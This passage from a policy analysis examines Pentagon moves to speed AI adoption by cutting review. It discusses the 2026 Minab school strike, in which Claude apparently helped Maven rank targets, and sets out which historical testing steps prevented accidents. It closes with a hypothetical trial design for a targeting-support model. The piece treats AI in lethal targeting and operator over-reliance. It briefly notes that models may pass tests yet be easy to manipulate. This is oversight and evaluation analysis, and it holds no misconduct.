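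Kane and Chaudhry also argue that old testing methods do not suit these models. Testing a conventional program once may be enough because it does one job and stays the same, but a language model does many jobs and its supplier keeps replacing it. They cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models probably do better, but the wide range suggests that a test of one model is a poor guide to another.

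They add that skipping evaluation could slow adoption, because officers who do not know where a model fails will stop trusting it. Some evidence suggests that rules were not the only cause of delay. The seven leading projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had released nothing about their progress as of mid-August. They also complain that the June memorandum made no office responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable. That is partly unfair, since the memorandum does assign the job of writing test methods, but it does not specify who must test each new model or who will pay for the work.

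Using a power to waive rules well takes staff who can tell which requirements protect users and which only take time. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, and had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Under the "any lawful use" clause, a supplier that knows its model is unreliable at some task can no longer forbid that use in its contract, so government staff also have to find the weakness themselves.

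### The strike on a school in Minab

The Iran campaign began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Maven, a Palantir system, combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets. Officials described Claude's role more narrowly to The New York Times (2026), saying that it helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. The campaign reached about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Maven supported almost all of them, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

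On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Trump at first blamed Iran. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a preliminary military investigation had found by 11 March that the United States was responsible and that Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Planners believed the site was an Iranian naval base.

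The Pentagon gave the full inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, according to Egypt Independent. The general submitted findings in April. In May, Central Command's head said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

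The delay matters for safety as well as accountability. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. Other commanders, allies and the makers of the software could have learned from a prompt account of what went wrong.

### What caused the strike

Officials and journalists have proposed four causes, which may all have contributed.

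| Possible cause | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence about the site | Preliminary findings reported in March, and consistent accounts since | Why the database still listed the site as a base |
| Staff ignored warnings to recheck old data | Three sources who spoke to CNN in July | Who decided, and how many other targets they treated this way |
| Cuts to staff who protect civilians | Officials involved in the inquiry, as reported by Bloomberg in September | Whether those staff would have examined this target |
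| Too much reliance on AI | The same officials; in March others had called new technology an unlikely cause | What Maven displayed about the site, and what officers did with it |

Old intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike, but it is not a complete one. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly start with outdated images, and that targeters are supposed to treat them only as a starting point. The failure therefore probably lay in the step that should have caught the old data. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software carried warnings to verify the data again, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, staff skipped an existing check during a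 rushed operation, much as Ukraine's ammunition inspectors stopped testing some batches although no one had abolished the test.

AI's responsibility for the strike is less certain. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's report that investigators blamed overreliance on AI along with old imagery and staff cuts. The headline overstates the evidence, which lists AI as one of several contributors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, and the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. A human planner working from the same old record could have made the same recommendation.

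AI could still have contributed through speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If, for illustration, an analyst needs two hours to recheck a target, rechecking all of them would take 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A system that finds targets faster can overload the people who verify them, even if it makes no more errors than people did.

The waiver board was probably not a cause of the strike, which came only 50 days after Hegseth announced the board. Maven dates from 2017, and an official said the failures went back years, according to KEYT. The cut to DOT&E was probably not a cause either, since the immediate problem was the data on one site rather than an untested weapon.

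Another cut, the end of a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, is a more plausible contributor. The programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks. The administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. Their opinion is informed, but many of them had reason to value the programme, and nobody has shown that its staff would have looked at Minab.

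The public record therefore does not prove that either AI or reduced review caused the strike. The evidence is stronger for a skipped check than for AI, although it comes from anonymous sources. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Its commanders seem to regard missing verification as the main problem and AI as part of the remedy. That could work if the AI compares each target with recent images, but not if it relies on the same outdated records.

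### The figures an accident rate would need

One terrible strike cannot show whether AI or lighter review has made such mistakes more common. If Minab were the only misdirected strike among 13,000, and it may not have been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 2,300. There is also almost no comparison group, because Maven supported nearly every strike in the campaign, and earlier wars differed in targets, pace and weapons.

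A count of mistaken strikes would not be enough to separate AI's errors from those of the people checking it. If officers consider N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and checks catch a share c of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is:

N × e × (1 − c)

If an AI selects 13,000 targets with an error rate of 1 percent, and checks catch 99 percent of the errors, the expected number of errors that get through is 1.3. If haste lowers the share caught to 90 percent, that number rises to 13, even though the AI is no worse. Investigators who know only how many errors got through cannot tell whether the AI or the checks failed.

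| Figure to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Strikes, divided by whether AI helped select the target | Exposure |
| Strikes that hit something other than the intended military target | The accident rate, once divided by exposure |
| Wrong recommendations that staff caught in time | How often the AI errs, and how well people check it |
| Share of targets that staff rechecked, and the age of the data behind them | Whether skipping this check goes with more mistakes |
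| Hours or miles that autonomous boats and aircraft run without a human operator, with all collisions and losses | The accident rate in trials and in service |
| Waivers, with the system, the requirement and the end date | Which products skipped which checks |

The most informative comparison would be between rechecked targets and others, since both groups would come from the same campaign. But staff may recheck the most doubtful targets, which would make checking look less useful than it is.

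The Pentagon does release some related figures. It acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, a total that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The total includes no measure of exposure and does not show which strikes involved AI. Yearly totals for the other items would reveal little to an enemy, although the Pentagon might reasonably delay figures from a current campaign.

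The January strategy orders managers to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It contains no instruction to count accidents, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. Defence officials also told the GAO that their rules did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases. Project leaders therefore have much more reason to report rapid adoption than near misses.

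The strategy does not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish its waivers. Congress will learn of waivers for autonomous weapons, but those waivers cover only one kind of product and one set of rules. Without a list of the board's decisions, researchers cannot compare the AI systems that skipped a test with similar ones that passed it.

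## Which review functions prevented accidents and which only added delay

In 1955 American regulators got polio vaccine to the public sooner by no longer testing every lot before release, and contaminated lots paralysed children. In 2020 the makers of Covid-19 vaccines also got them to the public sooner, by beginning production while their trials were still running. This overlap removed only the wait between steps and caused no known injuries.

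The table sorts the main cases by whether review prevented accidents or only added delay. Nobody randomly chose which products were reviewed, so each verdict depends on how clearly the missing check explains the harm.

| Step | What officials or firms did | What followed | Strength of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | The US Navy took the Mark 14 torpedo to war without live shots at real targets; engineers never simulated a Titan rocket with the values it would fly | 21 months of faulty torpedoes; an $800 million satellite in a useless orbit | Strong: a realistic test would have exposed the faults | Load-bearing |
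| Independent testing | The Pentagon left more testing to manufacturers in the 1990s; the FDA let makers vouch for their own antibody tests in 2020 | Fewer large weapons met their reliability requirements; inaccurate tests went on sale | Moderate: weapons were also growing more complex, and nobody counted illness from false results | Load-bearing if somebody acts on the results |
| Acceptance testing of each batch or version | Regulators stopped testing every polio vaccine lot in 1955; Ukrainian inspectors apparently skipped some batches of mortar rounds in 2024 | 158 paralytic cases; a recall of tens of thousands of rounds | Strong for the vaccine, moderate for the rounds | Load-bearing |
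| Fresh review when the use changes | The RAF kept in-flight refuelling on the Nimrod without studying the fire hazard | A fire killed 14 people 24 years later | Moderate: one accident, with a probable cause | Probably load-bearing |
| Surveillance with power to stop use | Officials had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn two days after the first report; the Navy's weapons office disbelieved its submarine captains | The injections ended; the faulty torpedoes stayed in use | Strong that it limits harm | Load-bearing |
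| Duplicate approvals | Ukraine stopped reviewing the same drone documents twice | Faster approval | Weak: no defect rate from before the change | Mostly drag |
| Steps done in sequence that could overlap | Covid-19 vaccine makers and the MRAP vehicle programme ran tests and production together | Earlier delivery and some wasted money | Strong for the vaccines, moderate for the vehicles | Drag |
| Paper safety cases | Two companies and a ministry team signed off the Nimrod's | Four years of work missed the hazard | Strong, but from one aircraft | Drag if nobody checks the contents |
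| Repeated security authorisation of the same software | Each US armed service authorises software for itself | Waits of three to six months | Weak: no published comparison of breaches | Probably drag if nothing has changed |

### Checks that prevented harm

Realistic testing has the best evidence of preventing accidents, because investigators could usually identify the physical fault that a realistic test would have exposed. The number of tests matters much less. According to GAO's *Best Practices* (2000), the developers of the SLAM-ER, a Navy missile for attacking targets on land, ran over 6,000 tests. But the tests of the complete missile were unrealistic and hid some of its limits, and it failed when its users tried it under realistic conditions.

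The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford is a case against always requiring such tests before use. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wanted the Navy to set off an underwater charge near the ship before its first deployment, to find equipment that would fail under shock. The Navy proposed holding the trial after the deployment, since it could delay the ship by one to six months and the fleet already had fewer carriers than Congress required. The Navy also argued that component tests and trials on other ships reduced the need for the trial. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) judged the test office's concern valid, but the Navy also had good reason to avoid the delay.

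Independent testing matters most when the builder has a reason not to look closely. GAO found in 2000 that the managers of three weapons programmes had overruled their testers because of schedule or budget pressure. Waymo's record is evidence against requiring independent tests in every case. No federal agency tests its driverless-car software before release, yet its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo has to report its crashes, and California can restrict its permit, so many of its mistakes hurt the company itself. Makers of antibody tests faced less pressure to avoid mistakes in 2020, because buyers could not tell a false positive from a true one.

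The retests of Cutter's polio vaccine are good evidence for testing every batch. Wyeth's lot 236 is evidence against it, because a batch test misses anything it isn't sensitive enough to detect. In 2020 the FDA relied on Pfizer's and Moderna's own lot tests without a similar accident, but those vaccines contained no virus, so it mattered less who ran the tests.

A change of use can invalidate an earlier approval even when nobody alters the part that fails. The Mark 14's contact exploder had worked in a slower torpedo, and the Nimrod's hot pipe became far more dangerous once the aircraft refuelled in flight. But the Nimrod also weakens the case for a fresh review after such a change, because engineers had two later chances to find the danger and missed it both times. A fresh review helps only if the reviewers study how the new use could cause an accident.

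Surveillance stopped the Cutter injections quickly, but too late for most of the victims. It works better for faults that appear gradually or in small numbers. The power to stop use also works better when officials can apply it narrowly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets.

### Steps that mostly added delay

GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) provides the best evidence on duplicate approvals. It surveyed the managers of 24 large weapons programmes. Before a programme could enter its next stage, its managers had to supply up to 49 items of information, which took over two years on average. Reviews by other offices took up about half of that time. As many as 56 offices at eight levels could review one Air Force acquisition strategy, and each level had to wait for the one below to finish. One Navy engineering plan grew from 100 to 243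 pages as staff asked for additions, although the senior official responsible had asked for limited information.

The managers thought that these reviews added high value to only 10 percent of the documents. However, they are not neutral judges of their own reviewers, and the survey did not measure defects. One service's acquisition chief and some other senior officials told GAO that staff reviews ensured the documents were good enough for executives to use. But GAO noted that costs and schedules had not improved significantly as oversight grew, and that the Pentagon had managed the F-16 fighter successfully with fewer layers of oversight. Getting a requirement waived was also slow, and the managers of an F-22 upgrade received two of the 17 waivers they requested.

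Software companies release changes frequently, so they can compare approval methods more directly. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's DORA research programme, reports no evidence that formal approval by people outside a team reduced the share of changes that failed. Such approval slowed delivery, so teams released larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches were more likely to fail. DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests.

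Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found in 2021 that firms' approval boards had passed over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Changes still caused 24 percent of the high-severity incidents. A board that passes most changes may still be useful, since teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The FCA reported that firms with strong governance had more successful changes, and Regulation Tomorrow adds that success was higher the longer those arrangements had been in place.

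The verdict on duplicate approvals does not extend to repeated tests. In the 1954 polio field trial, the government laboratory and the manufacturers rejected different lots, so no single laboratory would have been enough. Another signature on the same document seldom catches what an earlier reviewer missed, and most of the Titan rocket's six checks never examined the value that would be used in flight.

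Overlapping testing with production works well when an early failure would waste only money. The Army bought 6,700 cargo trailers before tests showed that they damaged the trucks pulling them. The mistake was expensive, and most of the trailers went into storage.

Two steps can overlap only if neither needs the other's results. The developers of THAAD, an Army system for destroying incoming missiles, sent parts such as the seeker, which finds the target, into flight tests without testing them on the ground. GAO traced several of the flight failures to faults that ground tests could have found, and development took eight years instead of four. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes similar trouble with hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Hurried programmes replaced gradual tests of parts with full-scale flights, most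 of which failed.

The Nimrod's safety case only added delay because QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which is evidence against dismissing the method as a whole. An agency could tell safety cases that prevent accidents from those that only add delay by checking how often they have led someone to change a design or restrict a use.

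Security authorisation is formal permission to run software on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services studied. The Pentagon's AI strategy allows 30 days to deploy a new model. Performance testing also causes delay, because no service is formally required to consider another's results. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers could ignore the Air Force's evidence and start again.

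Courtney proposes a standard file that would accompany each model and list its origin, training data, components and test results. For programs that support missions without controlling weapons, a second service would then have 15 days to check what differed on its own network. If three services each took four months to assess a model, one after another, the last could use it after a year. With one full assessment followed by two simultaneous 15-day checks, all three could use it after four and a half months.

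Some repeated review is justified when a program is put to a new use. For example, a program approved for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment for devices that soldiers use in the field, often without a connection. An enemy might capture such a device, and the lack of a connection could delay a security update. The new assessment should cover whatever has changed.

### Where weapons programmes lose time

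Programme managers often blame testers for delays. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 weapons programmes that were delayed by about six months or more, some by as much as 15 years. Most had more than one cause of delay.

| Cause of delay | Programmes affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problems that testers found | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
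| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the tests | 26 |

Only operational testing found the problem in 17 of the 87 programmes, which supports keeping operational testing after developmental testing. All 26 programmes with trouble conducting tests also had another cause of delay. Often a ship, a target or a military unit was not available when the testers needed it.

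The analysts were defending their own office, and their main argument, that faults rather than tests caused the delays, depends partly on what counts as a cause. Without a test, a faulty weapon would have reached troops sooner. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how serious the fault was, which the totals do not show. The analysts also measured delay against each programme's schedule, so they did not count the months already set aside for testing. And they studied only late programmes, so they had no comparison with those that finished on time.

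Better support comes from a separate study that the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned in 2011. The chief's staff are responsible for delivering weapons, so their interest is opposite to the testers'. The study, based on interviews with senior officials, found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or time, according to DOT&E's director, Gilmore, in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. Gilmore's own review of 67 programmes that year found only one that testing alone had delayed, because the unit due to run the test had gone overseas. Operational testing averaged 0.65 percent of a programme's total cost.

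In a June 2015 audit, GAO, which belongs to neither side, asked the armed services to name programmes that had serious disputes with DOT&E, and they named 42 of 454. GAO studied ten of the most serious cases and found that DOT&E had a valid concern in every one. Three of the ten involved large costs or delays. For one class of destroyer, DOT&E wanted an uncrewed test ship that would cost $320 million to $470 million, because firing realistic missiles at a ship with a crew was too dangerous. DOT&E estimated that the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. Officials in the services still complained that approval of test plans took too long, and that senior testers sometimes rejected plans their own staff had accepted.

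A late decision did not always keep a weapon from the troops. The Air Force's Reaper drone reached its full-production decision more than seven years late, but deliveries continued as planned. Operational tests in 2002 showed that an upgraded version of the Patriot air-defence system did not meet all its main requirements. The Army postponed the full-production decision but kept buying missiles. In Iraq the next year, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. DOT&E does not claim that its tests revealed the cause of those deaths, so the case shows only that a late decision need not slow a weapon's use.

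### Faster tests

The Defense Science Board argued in 2024 that much of the waste occurs between tests. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work one after another and share their results poorly. The board recommended designing a single trial to serve several of these groups, an approach it called "test once, use the data many times". It also wanted more automated tests, and data from training and operations after delivery.

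Testing earlier can also save time. Boeing needed 300 engineers to correct late problems on its 747-400 airliner. For the 777, it built a laboratory that could run all the main components together in simulated flight, and it cut changes, errors and rework by more than 60 percent, according to GAO's 2000 report.

The board proposed separating software functions that could endanger people from the rest, so that only the dangerous ones would need the slower certification. Its example was Kessel Run, an Air Force team that writes software for planning air operations. Security officials approve the team's development environment instead of each program, and new code reaches users about eight hours after a programmer submits it. The team sometimes releases code before formal tests finish and fixes the bugs that users find. That is reasonable for software that cannot endanger people, but the board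 did not recommend it for safety-critical software.

The board advised against merging the Pentagon's test offices because it doubted that reorganisation would speed up testing and valued having an operational test office independent of development. It also found a $6.5 billion construction backlog at test sites, which would take 65 years to clear at the recent rate of about $100 million a year. Some of the waiting therefore comes from too few test sites rather than too many tests, and more money could shorten it, much as extra reviewers shortened the FDA's queue in the 1990s.

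### How AI models differ

A supplier's update replaces the version that testers approved, and the new version can have new faults even if its average score is better. In an invented example, an old model answers 200 of 10,000 test questions wrongly and its successor answers 150 wrongly. If both models make 90 of the same errors, the successor gets 60 questions wrong that the old model answered correctly. Staff who have learned where the old model fails will not expect those 60 errors. Testers should therefore put the same questions to both versions and list what got worse.

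The right testing routine depends on how fast a system must change. The Defense Science Board thought ordinary testing was adequate for a program that recognises tanks in images, since tanks change slowly. A device that blocks roadside bombs may need a new version within days, so most of the testing has to be automated, with a person reviewing the results. An electronic-warfare system that adapts during a battle leaves no time for review, so testers have to set and check limits on its behaviour beforehand.

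One language model can also summarise reports, write code and help choose targets, and testing it in one use gives little evidence about the others. Testing every use with the people who will rely on it is impractical. If each trial took 20 officers ten days, covering the Pentagon's 378 uses of AI would take 75,600 working days for each new model.

Courtney would match the review to the risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, and programs that support missions without controlling weapons would get the 15-day review. Targeting and autonomous weapons would need a full safety case. Courtney adds that current rules do not include deliberate attacks on a model as a formal stage of testing, so a model could perform well in its trials and still be easy to manipulate.

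Operators may also defer to a model because it writes fluently. A torpedo that fails to explode is obviously faulty, but a wrong summary can look like a right one. The risk depends on the model and its users together, so testing the model alone cannot measure it.

### A 30-day release

A hypothetical example is a new version of a model that helps staff officers check whether a site on a target list is still in military use. The numbers below are illustrative.

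| Work | Length | When, if steps overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare test cases from past operations | 7 days | Before the supplier releases the model |
| Security scan | 5 days | Days 1–5 |
| Automated comparison with the old version | 3 days | Days 1–3 |
| Attacks by specialists trying to mislead the model | 10 days | Days 1–10 |
| Trial with staff officers | 10 days | Days 6–15 |
| Analysis and decision | 5 days | Days 16–20 |

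The work takes 40 days if the steps are done in turn but 20 if they overlap, because the test cases do not depend on the new model and three of the checks can start at once. The officers' trial starts only after the scan and the comparison, since a bad result in either would make the trial pointless. The remaining ten days are enough for the supplier to correct a fault and the testers to repeat the automated comparison, but not for a second full trial with officers.

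Twenty officers who each judge eight sites a day would complete 1,600 cases in ten days, half with the model and half without. Suppose the testers plant 200 sites in each half where an old record gives the wrong answer. If officers miss 10 percent of these when working alone and 20 percent when using the model, the trial has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they miss only 15 percent with the model, the chance falls to about one in three, so the trial can detect serious over-reliance but would probably miss a modest amount.

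Even a good result would probably overstate how well the officers perform, because they will be more alert when a quarter of the records are wrong than when errors are rare. If only 1 percent were wrong, as might happen in real work, the 800 cases with the model would include eight sites with wrong records. Officers who caught all eight could still have a true miss rate of up to about 31 percent.

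Some questions therefore can't be answered until the model is in limited use, such as how well officers keep checking after several weeks, how often very rare errors occur, and whether an enemy learns to plant misleading reports. Two headquarters might use the model on 100 sites a day for 60 days, while a second officer rechecks every site without it. If each recheck takes two hours, this would occupy 25 officers full time, so the release has to stay small.

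The commander should decide in advance what result will end the trial. Suppose the acceptable rate is one wrong judgement per 1,000 sites after the first officer's check. That rate would produce an average of six wrong judgements over 6,000 sites, so the commander might stop the trial at twelve. If the true rate is one per 1,000, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 2 percent. If it is three per 1,000, the chance of stopping is about 95 percent. Permission should also expire after the 60 days, so that wider use requires a new decision.

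If the old version stays installed, staff can switch back to it the same day and lose only the new version's improvement. Delay does less harm here than it did to AIDS patients in the 1980s, who had no earlier treatment to fall back on. If the new version is much better, or repairs a dangerous fault in the old one, the commander has a reason to accept a shorter trial.
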